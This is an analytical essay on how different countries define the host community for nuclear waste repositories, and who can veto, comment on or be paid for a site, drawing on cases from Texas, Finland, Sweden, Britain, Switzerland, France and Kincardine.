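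The justices did not decide whether the NRC may license private storage away from reactors. But *A Merits Non-Dodge*, in The Regulatory Review, notes that Kavanaugh spent nearly a third of the majority opinion on the question. He wrote that history and precedent gave the NRC's view significant support.

Under the ruling, a council near a proposed site that only sends comments may lose its chance to go to court, even if the regulator ignores everything it wrote.

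The companies won the case but did not build. Interim Storage Partners, which held the Texas licence, responded that it did not plan to continue without the state's consent. As of 5 December 2026, there were no reports that it had resumed work.

In July 2025, Holtec told local backers of its nuclear waste storage project in New Mexico that the governor and legislature were obstacles to it, according to Axios' *Holtec abandons plans for private New Mexico nuclear waste site* (2025). In October, the company confirmed that it was cancelling the project because of an "untenable path forward", according to the American Nuclear Society's *Holtec pulls out of New Mexico SNF interim storage project* (2025). Twelve days after Holtec's announcement, the Fifth Circuit dismissed the challenge to the project's licence in *Fasken Land and Minerals v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025).

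Federal law generally reserves the regulation of nuclear safety to the NRC, so a court might have struck down either state's ban, but neither company waited for a ruling. A storage site needs water permits, roads and emergency services for decades, and a hostile state can make all of these difficult.

Holtec now wants to work with states that are "amenable" to storage, according to World Nuclear News' *Holtec cancels plans for New Mexico interim storage facility*. Some states may be amenable. McGinnis (2026) reports in the opinion article *Don't Ask States to Become Nuclear Waste Dumps* that states are competing for a role in a federal plan for nuclear "lifecycle" campuses.

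### Should the smaller or the larger government prevail?

One argument for letting the town decide is that people near the site get most of the construction noise and danger from a leak, so a distant majority should not outvote them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's rule that power should be proportional to stakes supports this. Another argument, from self-determination, is that a community should be free to accept a risk for the sake of its own future, even if its neighbours think that unwise.

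The burden argument gives a town a stronger claim to refuse a repository than to accept one, because a town that bears most of the risk still cannot accept the rest on other people's behalf. If Nye County had opposed Yucca Mountain, its closeness would have been an excellent reason to listen, especially since groundwater from the mountain flows towards farms there and not towards Las Vegas.

The argument is weaker still in New Mexico. The site was far from any town, and the four governments backing it were more like sellers than neighbours, because they owned the land and expected to profit.

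Copeland had an unusually strong claim because the waste was already there. The county's refusal ended a search that might have found a safer place for the waste than surface stores, and it did not protect the borough from a new burden. Still, having the waste did not give Copeland a right to choose Ennerdale as the burial site.

Self-determination is hard to apply without deciding how long a community's decision should stand. Andrews County invited the waste and withdrew the invitation after at least five years. If the original agreement had been binding, residents would have had to abide by a decision that their commissioners had unanimously abandoned. But a company can hardly invest in a site that will operate for decades if the community can always change its mind. The British plan, which let councils withdraw until construction, was a reasonable compromise, but it needed to be written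 into law.

The county or state can reply that the effects spread through a shared economy. The Texas governor's office objected to storing waste near the world's most productive oilfield. In its Supreme Court filing, Fasken Land and Minerals (2024) added that the New Mexico site bordered two watersheds covering nearly all of both states. A serious accident could therefore hurt people far from either host. But this doesn't show how likely such an accident is, and if the chance is small enough, most of those people have only a slight stake.

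A state or county has a stronger claim to a say when waste would travel through other communities it represents. Andrews County could not consent for Bexar County, but Texas represents both. Nevada represented both Nye County and the people of Las Vegas who did not want shipments near their homes. This argument gives Cumbria little support, because a repository in the west of the county would have shortened the journey for most of the country's waste.

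Reputation matters most to places that depend on tourism, such as Las Vegas and the Lake District. Yet Las Vegas grew rapidly while the government was testing nuclear weapons in the nearby desert, and Martin acknowledged that Sellafield and the Lake District had coexisted successfully for decades. Tourists may be harder to deter than the councillors supposed, although a new repository would attract more attention than a plant people are used to.

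These arguments for the county or state also support a national government that wants to overrule them. Americans across the country paid for Yucca Mountain and had an interest in moving used fuel away from reactors, so Congress could claim to represent everyone affected. Nevada could fairly answer that Congress was imposing a burden on a state that was trying to keep it out. A larger government needs a much better reason to force waste on a smaller one than to stop it from accepting waste.

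That difference supports the states' position in New Mexico and Texas, where a refusal cost the hosts some hoped-for income and left the fuel where it already was. It gives less support to Cumbria County Council, because the waste was already in Copeland and a refusal left it there. The county could have protected its tourist trade with a narrower veto, insisting that surface buildings stay out of the national park, as the councils' advisers had recommended, while the desk studies went ahead elsewhere.

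## How do other countries' laws draw the line around the host?

Cumbria County Council could stop the 2013 search because ministers had promised it a veto. In Finland and Sweden, statute gives the power to refuse a repository only to the municipality where it would stand, not to the county, region or neighbouring towns. Switzerland abolished a regional veto, and France never gave its municipalities one.

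### Finland: one council decides and its neighbours comment

A repository in Finland needs a "decision-in-principle", a government finding that the project is in line with the overall good of society. Under the *Nuclear Energy Act* (1987), the government must first ask for statements from the council of the proposed host municipality and from the neighbouring municipalities. It cannot approve the project unless the host is in favour, but it can do so over a neighbour's objection. People living near the site can also write to the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment or speak at a public meeting.

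Finland's parliament votes after the government has approved a project. It can cancel that approval, but it cannot approve a project that the host has refused. The Finnish host's veto is therefore stronger than Nevada's, which Congress could override.

Eurajoki, a municipality on Finland's west coast, has had nuclear reactors on its island of Olkiluoto since the 1970s. Its council voted for the repository by 20 to 7 in January 2000, and Parliament approved it in May 2001. Eurajoki could have vetoed the repository at that stage, but not later, when Posiva, the company building it, applied for construction and operating licences. Rauma, a neighbouring town with several times as many people, could only comment.

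The rule is easy to apply because officials need only a map of municipal boundaries, not an estimate of harm. But those boundaries have nothing to do with the repository, and they can change. Luvia, one of Eurajoki's neighbours, merged with it in 2017, so its residents would now count as part of the host community in another such decision, although they live no closer to the site.

The same boundary determines who receives the tax revenue. Finnish municipalities may charge a higher rate of property tax on nuclear facilities, including a repository. The revenue goes to the municipality where the buildings stand, and the Act gives the neighbours no share.

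A draft revision would let the government approve nuclear projects without a vote in Parliament, which would only receive a report, according to Helsinki Times' *Government to decide on nuclear projects under new law*. Rauma's residents would lose more from that change than Eurajoki's, because members of Parliament are the only people Rauma's residents elect who have a binding vote on such a project.

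### Sweden: two vetoes and a narrow way round them

Under chapter 17, section 6 of Sweden's Environmental Code, the government may permit a nuclear facility only if the council of the municipality where it would stand has approved it, according to *The licensing process* by Kärnavfallsrådet, Sweden's nuclear waste council. The Swedish plan involves two municipalities, Oskarshamn and Östhammar. Oskarshamn already has the national store for used fuel and would get a plant to seal the fuel in copper canisters. The repository would be at Forsmark in Östhammar, farther up the Baltic coast. Each municipality had a veto only over the facility within its borders, but the plan needed both facilities, so either council could have held up the whole project.

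The Code makes an exception for nuclear waste. The government may overrule a municipality's refusal if the facility is exceptionally important to the nation, unless another site would be more suitable or a suitable site exists in another municipality that would probably accept it. When the waste company SKB chose Forsmark in 2009, it passed over a site in Oskarshamn, which had also been willing to take part. If Östhammar had then refused, the government would have struggled to show that there was no alternative site.

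In *The Municipal Veto Must Be Respected*, Folkkampanjen, a campaign group opposed to nuclear power, objected to proposals for such an override. Under the older law, Parliament had to pass a special Act to set a veto aside, which guaranteed a public debate. The group feared that the government would be able to do it with a simple decision. The Code now gives the government that power, but the conditions are strict enough that it would be hard to use while any other municipality was interested in hosting.

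The power belongs to councils, not residents. Östhammar planned an advisory referendum for March 2018 but cancelled it. Its council later approved the used-fuel repository and the expansion of an existing one for less radioactive waste, according to the municipality. World Nuclear News' *Environmental permit granted for Swedish repository* reports that the government gave its approval on 27 January 2022 and that a court has since granted the environmental permit.

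In Sweden, unlike in Finland, most of the promised benefits were for the municipality that lost the repository. Under a 2009 agreement, SKB and its owners promised the two competing municipalities development projects worth up to about 2 billion kronor, with a quarter for the winner and three-quarters for the loser. The winner would get the jobs and investment anyway, so the larger share compensated the loser for years of work. It also meant that both councils would gain from taking part, whichever site was chosen. The neighbouring municipalities were not part of the agreement.

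Sweden has few communities along transport routes, because the fuel travels by sea in a purpose-built ship, the M/S Sigrid (Swedish government, *Sweden’s Eighth National Report under the Joint Convention*, 2024). The sea also connects the site to other countries, so Sweden consulted states around the Baltic under the Espoo Convention, a United Nations treaty on environmental effects that cross borders. A country that might suffer significant harm has a right to be notified, to receive information and to comment. The country making the decision must take due account of the comments but does not have to follow them. Finland, Switzerland, France and Britain have also joined the treaty, so neighbouring countries can expect at least to be consulted if a repository might seriously affect them.

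### Britain: a host community built from electoral wards

After 2013 the British government stopped treating a council area as the host. The current rules, set out in its May 2024 policy framework, keep the basic design of its *Implementing geological disposal* (2018). Anyone can propose an area, including a landowner or a single resident. A working group then draws a "Search Area" made up of whole electoral wards, the small districts that elect local councillors. The search can continue only if at least one council joins a Community Partnership.

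Once there is a particular site to discuss, the partnership defines a second area, the "Potential Host Community". Its residents take part in a Test of Public Support, and if they refuse, the project cannot go ahead there. The test could be a referendum, a consultation or an opinion poll. The area includes every ward that contains any of the following:

1. a surface or underground part of the repository;
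2. associated development, such as a jetty or a temporary road, or land needed to reduce the project's effects;
3. transport links from the site to the nearest port, railhead or main road network, which begins where minor roads meet the nearest A road;
4. direct physical effects of investigating, building or operating the repository.

The third item is unusual because it gives some people a vote because they live on a transport route. It would include a village on the lane between the site and the A road, but not a town farther along the A road. At Revell, where the access road would join Highway 17 directly, the same rule would include almost nobody on the route.

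Later guidance may have shortened even that stretch. The 2024 framework covers wards containing transport "links/routes" without saying whether they have to be new. *What is a Test of Public Support?* (2025), from Nuclear Waste Services, the government body running the search, describes these as wards where the project requires new links. On that reading, a village would get a vote if builders put a new road through it, but not if lorries used the existing one. The villagers might reasonably think the second case is worse, since a new road could bypass their houses. The framework is the more authoritative document, so a partnership could still choose the wider reading.

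The government justifies the boundary on the grounds that only people directly affected should have the final say. This is close to the all-affected principle with a threshold, but it counts only physical effects. Damage to the Lake District's reputation, one of the county's main arguments in 2013, would not bring any ward inside the boundary. If the boundary runs close to another council's area, the partnership has to consider talking to people there, but they cannot take part in the test.

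Adding wards can also weaken the people nearest the repository. Suppose that the ward with the surface buildings has 4,000 voters, of whom 60 per cent are against. Two more wards along the access road have 3,000 voters each, and 60 per cent of them are in favour. If everyone votes, the result is

for: 1,600 + 1,800 + 1,800 = 5,200

against: 2,400 + 1,200 + 1,200 = 4,800

so a simple majority would accept the repository over the objection of the ward that has to live beside it. No ward has a veto of its own. This avoids the risk of one ward blocking the project, but it also means that Ennerdale, which voted overwhelmingly against a repository in its own referendum, could lose again under the new rules.

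Councils still decide whether to withdraw the area from the search and when to hold the test. If a district and a county council both belong to the partnership, they must agree before taking either step. A county council can therefore no longer end a search alone, as Cumbria's did, but it could still block the project by staying in the partnership and never agreeing to hold the test.

### How the British rules worked in Lincolnshire and Cumbria

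Nuclear Waste Services' *Finding a suitable site for a Geological Disposal Facility* (2024) lists three areas covered by the search in November 2024: Mid Copeland and South Copeland in Cumbria, and Theddlethorpe on the Lincolnshire coast. All three plans would put the tunnels under the seabed and the surface buildings on land. The Search Areas stop at the shore because people live only on the land.

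In Lincolnshire, the county council voted in June 2025 to leave the search for a repository site, and East Lindsey, the district council, had also decided to pull out. The rules require only one council representing the area, so the search could have continued without the county if East Lindsey had stayed. With both gone, it had to end. Residents had not yet had a Test of Public Support, so the councils made the decision for them.

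In Cumbria, a local government reorganisation unrelated to nuclear waste changed the boundary of a search area. The South Copeland Search Area first consisted of two wards, Millom and Black Combe & Scafell, but its boundary had to change on 1 April 2023, according to the South Copeland GDF Community Partnership. On the same day, Cumberland Council replaced both Copeland's council and the county council in west Cumbria. The county council that refused in 2013 no longer exists, and the council that now covers the east and south of the county has no role in the search.

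Cooper (2026) reports in *What next for UK's nuclear waste disposal plans?* that officials are now looking at an area under the sea and at land near Seascale and Haverigg. Nuclear Waste Services recommended in May 2026 where to drill deep boreholes, but the government has published neither the recommendation nor a decision. David Moore, the councillor whose ward includes Sellafield and Seascale, fears that the community will "get frustrated and walk away from the process". Mark Fryer, Cumberland's leader, also wants a decision soon. Environmental groups have already left the South Copeland partnership, quitting in July, according to Cavanagh (2026) in *Cumbrian environmental groups quit GDF nuclear waste talks*.

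Drilling does not require a Test of Public Support, and choosing a site could take another 10 to 15 years. Until Nuclear Waste Services has a fairly detailed design, nobody can know which wards would contain the repository's roads and buildings. Residents near Seascale and Haverigg therefore live with the search without knowing whether they will get a vote.

The boundary for funding is set much earlier. Each community with a partnership can receive up to £1 million a year for local projects, rising to £2.5 million once deep drilling begins. Projects anywhere in the Search Area can apply, but councils may not use the money to fill gaps in their budgets. The community that hosts the repository would get a larger, unspecified investment instead. A village in the Search Area could benefit from this funding for a decade and then have no vote because it falls outside the final community boundary.

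All of this is government policy, not a statutory right. The energy minister Michael Shanks confirmed in May 2026 that the search still required a willing community (Shanks (2026), in *Radioactive Waste*). But the 2018 policy reserved the government's right to try another approach if this one seemed unlikely to work. That reservation matters more now that the search has narrowed from three areas in two counties to west Cumbria alone.

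### Switzerland: no local veto, but a seat for German neighbours

Voters in the Swiss canton of Nidwalden rejected a repository at Wellenberg twice, in 1995 and 2002. In 2003, Parliament passed a Nuclear Energy Act that took away the cantons' power to refuse. The Federal Council, the national government, now decides, and Parliament has to approve. Citizens can force a national referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures.

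The same Act widened the range of parties the government must consult. Article 44 requires the responsible department to involve the host canton, as well as neighbouring cantons and countries in the immediate vicinity of the site, in preparing the decision. The department must take their concerns into account unless this would restrict the project disproportionately. The same provision therefore covers Germany and the Swiss cantons, but gives none of them a veto.

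In September 2022 Nagra, the body responsible for Swiss nuclear waste, proposed Nördlich Lägern in the canton of Zürich as the site for a repository. The repository's surface buildings would be in the municipality of Stadel. The area borders Hohentengen, a German municipality in the district of Waldshut, according to the German parliament's research service (Bundestag (2023)).

Switzerland's federal energy office defines a siting region by listing municipalities that are close to the planned facilities or might be affected by them, according to its August newsletter (Bundesamt für Energie, 2026). These municipalities get special rights to take part. The office says they are affected in a formal sense, and admits that it is less obvious than it first seems who really carries the burden. Either ground for inclusion can apply to a German municipality as easily as to a Swiss one.

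The slides for Jürg Grau's talk *Über Geld spricht man nicht* (2022) list six German municipalities in a siting region, three in the district of Waldshut and three in the district of Konstanz. The region is apparently Zürich Nordost, another candidate at the time. All its municipalities were within 15 to 20 kilometres. This area is much larger than the Finnish one, but each municipality in it has much less power.

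Since 2011, each region has had a regional conference of municipalities, interest groups and residents. During the second stage of the search, the conferences commented on where to put the surface buildings. In the third stage, they have been discussing how to improve the design and support the region's development, according to the Bundesamt für Energie's *Regional participation*. These choices matter to people who will live beside the entrance, but they do not include whether to build there.

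The Swiss government expects to decide in 2029 and Parliament in 2030, with a possible referendum in 2031 (Bundesamt für Energie). Only at the referendum would the border make a legal difference to individuals, because Swiss citizens in Stadel could vote and their neighbours in Hohentengen could not. But Stadel has a few thousand people in a country with more than five million voters, so its residents would have almost no chance of changing the result, and the vote would give them little protection.

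### How Switzerland would share its payments

Swiss officials distinguish two kinds of payment. The first compensates for provable harm clearly traceable to the repository. The law already covers some of these harms, and the region's municipalities and the waste producers are supposed to settle the rest by contract. A region receives the second kind for helping with a national task, whether or not the repository causes harm (Bundesamt für Energie).

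The second kind is by far the easier to plan for. In 2015 the waste producers' cost estimates included about 800 million Swiss francs for it, which the producers were gradually paying into the national disposal fund. The Federal Council (Bundesrat, 2015) concluded that no new law was necessary. The producers, the canton and the region would negotiate under an official guide. Federal law therefore sets no formula for dividing the money among municipalities, and any share for Hohentengen depends on what the parties agree.

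There are precedents for paying neighbours. Switzerland's interim store for radioactive waste pays about 2 million francs a year to its host and four neighbouring municipalities, whereas the Gösgen power station pays a similar sum to its host alone (Jordi 2022, *Abgeltungen in der Entsorgung radioaktiver Abfälle*). Jordi, of the federal energy office, also quotes an earlier working group on Wellenberg, which said a host region performs a service for everyone who lives in Switzerland. By that reasoning, a German municipality has at least as good a claim to payment as a Swiss one, because it would be serving a country it does not belong to.

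Grau warns in the slides that municipalities feel more affected when there is money to be had. That is a reason to decide which municipalities belong to a region before discussing the sum. Claims made after money is on offer may still be true, since a council with nothing to gain has little reason to spend time documenting a burden. Grau also expected municipalities in several cantons and two countries to find it hard to negotiate as one, and wanted a delegation with a clear legal and political mandate.

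### The United States: counties with money and standing

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act gives the state the right to object formally and gives counties a separate status. It defines an "affected unit of local government" as the local government with jurisdiction over the site. The energy secretary may add local governments that are "contiguous" with that one, meaning they share a boundary with it.

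At Yucca Mountain the host was Nye County. The Department of Energy at first recognised few of its neighbours as affected, and Esmeralda County in Nevada and Inyo County in California went to court over their exclusion. The department eventually recognised ten counties, nine in Nevada plus Inyo. Inyo's recognition did not give California the right to file a notice of disapproval, even though groundwater from the mountain flows towards the county.

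A county with this status receives grants to study the project, monitor the work, inform its residents and prepare a request for help with the project's effects. It can also send comments to the department. The regulator's rules allow it to become a party to the licensing case if it files specific objections. That right is valuable in light of *NRC v. Texas*, which Texas lost because it had commented without becoming a party.

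Sharing a boundary is a crude test in Nevada, where counties are huge. Nye County is larger than Switzerland, so a county could qualify even if its border with Nye was far from the mountain, while a city on the transport route could not qualify unless it touched Nye. The Act uses a different test for Native American tribes. A tribe counts if the site is on its reservation, or if the project might substantially harm rights it holds elsewhere under a treaty ratified by Congress. The interior secretary has to agree that the harm would be substantial. This test is closer to Eagle Lake's argument at Revell, because it depends on rights in the land rather than on where people live.

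Nevada once tried to redraw the line around the host. The federal government compensates the local government at the site for the taxes it could have charged. In 1987 the state legislature cut an uninhabited square of desert around Yucca Mountain out of Nye County and named it Bullfrog County. To direct the payments to the state, the legislature put the county seat in the state capital, more than 200 miles away, and set a very high property tax. A court found the law unconstitutional, and the legislature abolished the county in 1989.

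### France: a paid zone without a veto

France plans to bury its most dangerous waste about 500 metres under the countryside near Bure, on the border between the departments of Meuse and Haute-Marne. Neither the departments nor any municipality can refuse the project. The national government grants the licence, and Parliament has passed laws setting the conditions for it.

French law instead draws several lines for different purposes. Under the Environmental Code, each of the two departments involved has a public body that distributes money to support the local economy. Municipalities in a "zone of proximity" can join it, along with the department, the region, the state and the waste agency, Andra. The government sets the zone's boundary by decree after consulting the departmental councils. Each body receives about €30 million a year from taxes on nuclear operators.

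A smaller share goes directly to municipalities with any land within ten kilometres of the main entrance to the underground works, in proportion to their population. The formula counts all of a municipality's residents, including those who live well outside that distance, even if only one field lies within it.

A third line, the "consultation zone", determines which local authorities the government must ask for an opinion before it licenses the repository. Residents can take part in a public inquiry wherever they live. The latest inquiry closed on 16 July 2026 after 3,166 contributions, according to nuclear-news' *Cigéo Nuclear Waste Project Receives Favorable Opinion With Two Reservations* (2026). The inquiry commission gave the project a favourable opinion in August, with reservations about parliamentary oversight and about whether operators could reverse the storage.

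The municipalities could not have blocked either the underground laboratory or the repository, so opponents are not quite right when they say, as they often do, that the payments buy consent. The payments began around the laboratory, long before anyone applied to build the repository. The money may still discourage objections, since a small municipality that depends on a grant has a reason to stay on good terms with whoever pays it. A veto would at least give the municipality some bargaining power.

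### Where the veto and the money part company

Finland gives both the veto and the money to one municipality. Sweden gives two municipalities a veto each and pays both, but the larger payment goes to the one without the repository. Britain first funds a Search Area and later gives the vote to a community with different boundaries. In Switzerland, the United States and France, local governments can receive money but cannot veto the repository.

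Governments tend to define the host community more narrowly when they give it more power, because another grant only costs money, whereas another veto might stop the project. Britain partly avoids this problem by counting several wards as one community, which lets it include more residents without adding vetoes.

A broad definition of the affected community is therefore weak evidence that a country takes the host's neighbours seriously. Hohentengen has a place in the Swiss process that Rauma never had in the Finnish one, but neither could stop the repository near it. The Swiss rules are still better for neighbours, because Hohentengen can influence the design and may be paid. They are worse for the host, because Stadel cannot refuse its repository, as Eurajoki could.

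None of the six countries gives people across a national border a veto. Switzerland comes closest to treating foreign neighbours as equals, by including them in the siting region. The American grants can go to local governments across a state line, but the Act has no similar category for local governments in Canada or Mexico. In the other countries, foreigners mostly have the right to comment.

These laws also rely on a site having a local government. Under the Finnish or Swedish rule, no municipality could have refused the Revell site, because the site isn't in one. The British wards and the Swiss list would handle such a place better, since both can be used to identify first which areas the project affects and then who lives there.

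| Country | How the law draws the line | Who can refuse | Who is only heard | Who is paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Boundary of the host municipality | Host council, with no override | Neighbouring municipalities; other states by treaty | Host, through property tax |
| Sweden | Boundary of each municipality with a facility | Each host council, with a narrow government override | Neighbouring municipalities; Baltic states by treaty | Both hosts, by agreement |
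| Britain | Wards with the site, related works, short transport links or direct physical effects | Residents of those wards together; councils can withdraw earlier | People in neighbouring council areas | Search Area first, then the host community |
| Switzerland | List of municipalities that are near or might be affected | No canton or municipality; a national referendum is possible | Host and nearby cantons, the siting region and Germany | Siting region, by negotiation; German members may share |
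| United States | County with the site, plus adjoining counties the energy secretary adds | Host state, unless Congress overrides it | Affected counties, which can also be parties to licensing | Host state and affected counties, including one in California |
| France | Separate zones for opinions and for funds | No local government | Authorities in the consultation zone; anyone in the public inquiry | Both departments and municipalities near the site |

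## Did drawing the line differently change the outcome?

Repository proposals usually differ in rock, money and politics as well as in who can vote, so most comparisons cannot isolate the effect of where the line was drawn. A proposal at Kincardine, on the Ontario shore of Lake Huron, comes closest to a test. The number of communities that could refuse it grew from one to two, while the site and basic design stayed the same.

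### The repository at Kincardine

Ontario Power Generation (OPG) wanted to bury 200,000 cubic metres of waste such as protective clothing and old reactor parts, but no used fuel. Most of the waste came from its power stations, and OPG already kept it in a surface store on the Bruce nuclear site in Kincardine. According to the federal Joint Review Panel's *Environmental Assessment Report* (2015), the tunnels would have been 680 metres down in limestone, about 1.2 kilometres from the lake.

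OPG signed a hosting agreement with Kincardine in 2004. Under the agreement, OPG promised the municipality and four of its neighbours C$35.7 million over 30 years, according to Electricity Forum's *Kincardine Council backs nuclear disposal*. Kincardine measured support with a poll rather than a referendum. At the federal hearings, some participants called the poll's question biased, and others complained that later surveys reached too few seasonal residents.

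Opposition spread far beyond the communities that received payments. A campaign group counted 186 cities, counties and other governments that had passed resolutions against the project, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *OPG sticking to its guns on Lake Huron nuclear waste storage site*. WISE International, an anti-nuclear organisation, put the population of 182 such communities in Canada and the United States at more than 22 million by the end of 2015. Some participants told the panel that the "willing host" should be the whole Great Lakes basin, which supplies drinking water to about 40 million people.

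None of those governments could refuse the project. In May 2015 the panel concluded that the project was unlikely to cause significant harm. Ministers postponed their decision until after that year's election, but in January 2017 OPG still called Kincardine the right site, according to The Times Herald's *OPG rejects other sites for nuclear waste storage* (2017).

By then OPG had given one more community, the Saugeen Ojibway Nation, the power to stop the project. The Bruce site is in the Nation's territory, and in August 2013 OPG's president promised its chiefs in a letter that the company would not build without their people's support. The letter annoyed the panel. *The DGR and the current review process*, a campaign page by Friends of Bruce, quotes the panel's reply that it would base its recommendations on evidence and not on "various agreements from outside parties". The Nation's veto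 therefore came from the company's promise, like the vetoes that NWMO gave its hosts.

The Nation's members voted in January 2020. *Overwhelmingly Rejected* (Narine, 2020) reports that everyone aged 16 or over could vote by post, online or in person. Members rejected the repository by 1,058 votes to 170, or 86 per cent to 14. Within days OPG said it would look for alternatives (World Nuclear News, *OPG to explore alternatives to deep geologic repository*, 2020), and it formally ended the project that June.

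The vote clearly caused OPG to withdraw, so the extra veto ended the project. Without the promise, the project might still have failed, because ministers could have refused it or the Nation could have challenged it in court.

In this case, the power to refuse also mattered much more than the number of objectors. OPG had not withdrawn in the years after the panel's report, despite resolutions on behalf of 22 million people, but it did so within a few days of a ballot in which 1,058 people voted against the project. Dan Kildee, a Michigan congressman whose constituents had no vote in the ballot, had opposed the project since 2013 and called the result "a big win for the Great Lakes", according to Michigan Public (2020).

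The waste stayed in the surface store in the Nation's territory, although the panel had judged burial safer over the long term. OPG's spokesman, Fred Kuntz, said the company might look for another site, possibly in northern Ontario. If it does, the Nation's refusal will have moved the decision to people who had no part in the vote.

### What another veto does to the odds

If k communities each agree with probability p, independently of one another, the chance that all of them agree is

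P = pᵏ

With p = 0.7, the chance that every community agrees is 49 per cent for two communities and 17 per cent for five. The last column of the table shows how likely each community must be to agree for there to be an even chance that they all do.

| Communities with a veto | Chance if each is 70% likely to agree | Chance if each is 90% likely to agree | Likelihood each needs for an even chance |
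|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 49% | 81% | 71% |
| 5 | 17% | 59% | 87% |
| 10 | 3% | 35% | 93% |

Real communities do not decide independently. They read the same safety studies, and an accident at a repository abroad would worry all of them at once. Suppose there is a probability c that all of them follow the same shared judgement, and otherwise they decide separately. The chance of agreement is then

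P = c × p + (1 − c) × pᵏ

For five communities with p = 0.7 and c = 0.5, this gives 43 per cent instead of 17. If they always decided alike, the figure would be 70 per cent, the same as for one community.

One community's agreement can also make another's refusal more likely. For example, a choice of road that pleases one town may send the lorries through another. If two communities each have a 30 per cent chance of refusing, and never both refuse, the chance that at least one refuses is 60 per cent, which leaves a 40 per cent chance that both agree. The chance of agreement between two such communities can therefore be anywhere from 40 to 70 per cent, and the usual figure of 49 per cent is correct only if their decisions are independent.

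Another weakness of the formula is that a veto can change p, each community's likelihood of agreeing. A company that needs a second community's agreement has a reason to offer better terms or a safer design. If that raised p from 70 to 85 per cent, a project facing two vetoes would have a 72 per cent chance, slightly better than the 70 per cent it had with one. This may be optimistic. At Kincardine, OPG had been talking to the Nation since 2003 and held 22 sessions with its members in 2019, and still lost heavily.

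### Adding voters instead of vetoes

A siting body could also include the neighbours by counting everyone's votes together. This can change the result in either direction, because a large group of supporters can outvote a community that refuses, whereas adding another veto can only turn a yes into a no.

The Saugeen Ojibway Nation voted against the repository by a margin of 888. If OPG had combined those votes with the votes of a town where 3,000 people took part, the repository would have won with the support of 65 per cent of the town's voters. The Nation would have counted as part of the affected community but lost its power to protect its territory.

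The vote in South Bruce, the southern candidate for Canada's used-fuel repository, was so close that a small number of new voters could have reversed the result. In the referendum of 28 October 2024, 1,604 people voted for hosting the repository and 1,526 against, a margin of 78 votes, with 51.2 per cent in favour. About 69 per cent of the 4,525 eligible voters took part, according to CTV News' *South Bruce residents vote in favour of hosting nuclear waste project*. The result was binding under Ontario law because turnout was above half. Some residents wanted a recount, but the council unanimously accepted the result without one, as Sarnia News Today's *South Bruce council unanimously accepts referendum results* (2024) reports.

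If 40 supporters had changed their minds, the repository would have lost. It would also have lost if South Bruce had included 400 voters from neighbouring municipalities who were 60 per cent against, or 800 who were 55 per cent against. Within the existing boundary, nearly 1,400 eligible people did not vote, and the repository would have lost if they had voted 53 to 47 against.

A no from South Bruce would not have moved the repository, since NWMO chose Revell anyway. But it could have changed the bargaining, because Wabigoon Lake had not yet announced its decision and NWMO would have had no other site if the Nation refused.

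Ignace's result was much safer. In an online ballot in April 2024, 495 people voted in favour and 133 against, according to RNA News' *Ontario campaigners opposed to nuclear waste dumps suffer setbacks*, a text sympathetic to the opponents. Melgund's 49 residents could not have changed that outcome even if all had voted no, but Dryden's could have. If 3,700 Dryden residents, about half the city's population, had voted and 55 per cent of them had been against, the combined result would have been a narrow no. Dryden's council has never asked residents for their view, so nobody knows whether they lean that way.

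### Are the people nearest a site the most opposed?

Moving the line outwards makes refusal more likely only if the people it brings in are less favourable than those already inside. Surveys about hypothetical repositories suggest that support instead grows with distance. A 2012 internet survey of 2,017 American adults, reported in *Public Preferences Related to Consent-Based Siting of Radioactive Waste Management Facilities* (Jenkins-Smith, Silva and colleagues, 2013), told respondents that a repository would be 50, 100 or 300 miles from their home, with the distance chosen at random. Average support fell steadily as the distance shrank, and at 50 miles it was about 23 per cent lower than when the question gave no distance.

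In a 2010 survey, 39 per cent of people said they would be more opposed to a mined repository if it were within 50 miles, but 30 per cent said they would be more supportive (Jenkins-Smith, 2011, *Public Beliefs, Concerns and Preferences Regarding the Management of Used Nuclear Fuel*). Some of the more supportive group may have been thinking of jobs.

The pattern reversed around a real repository, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico. *Reversing Nuclear Opposition* (Jenkins-Smith, Silva and colleagues, 2011) used 35 statewide surveys from 1990 to 2001 to study opinion on the plant. Acceptance was highest among people living closest to it. Acceptance was also higher near the transport route, which the researchers had not expected. By Jenkins-Smith's estimate, more than 60 per cent of people within 40 miles (64 kilometres) supported the plant, compared with half or fewer of those more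 than 160 miles away.

The boundary could therefore have decided a referendum there. Early in the debate, New Mexicans opposed opening the plant by two to one, and a majority consistently supported it only after it began taking waste in 1999. A statewide vote would probably have stopped it, while a vote around Carlsbad, the nearest city, might well have approved it. Timing could matter as much as the boundary, because the plant's opening increased support more than any other official step.

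Cumbria's 2012 poll gives weaker support for the same pattern. Pollsters interviewed 1,000 people in each of three areas. According to World Nuclear News, 68 per cent of people in Copeland supported joining the search, compared with 51 per cent in Allerdale and 50 per cent in the rest of the county. Copeland's lead is far too large to be a sampling accident, but the one-point gap between Allerdale and the rest of the county could be. The poll is therefore evidence that Copeland was unusual, but not that support fell steadily with distance. Within Copeland, the parish of Ennerdale was overwhelmingly against hosting a repository itself.

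Support was higher still in Sweden, where 86 per cent of residents of Östhammar and Oskarshamn backed the plans for their municipalities in 2023, according to SKB's *Record level of support for final repository* (2023). SKB commissioned the poll, though from an outside firm. The poll left out the neighbouring municipalities, so it cannot show whether hosts were more supportive than their neighbours.

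Living near nuclear waste does not always reassure people. Bassett, Jenkins-Smith and Silva (1996), in *On-site storage of high level nuclear waste*, surveyed residents near existing stores and found concerns similar to those in Nevada. In the 2012 survey, people who learned that they already lived within 25 miles of stored used fuel were more willing than others to accept a repository 100 miles away, but the difference was not statistically reliable at 50 or 300 miles.

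Respondents to the same survey most often said that a majority of the people living within 50 miles should be able to block a site (68 per cent), followed by a majority of the state's voters (57 per cent). A 50-mile (80-kilometre) circle around Revell would give Dryden the most votes.

### Jobs, money, trust and the choice of whom to ask

Existing nuclear jobs could explain much of the support near these sites. According to Resource's trade report *Cumbrian residents back nuclear repository site*, 45 per cent of employed people in Copeland and Allerdale worked at Sellafield. Jobs and existing waste were also the main reasons people gave for supporting the search. Kincardine is similar, since it stores about 47 per cent of Canada's used fuel, according to the municipality. If jobs are the real cause, a wider boundary lowers support by bringing in people who do not work in the industry, and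 it might not lower support at all in a region full of nuclear workers.

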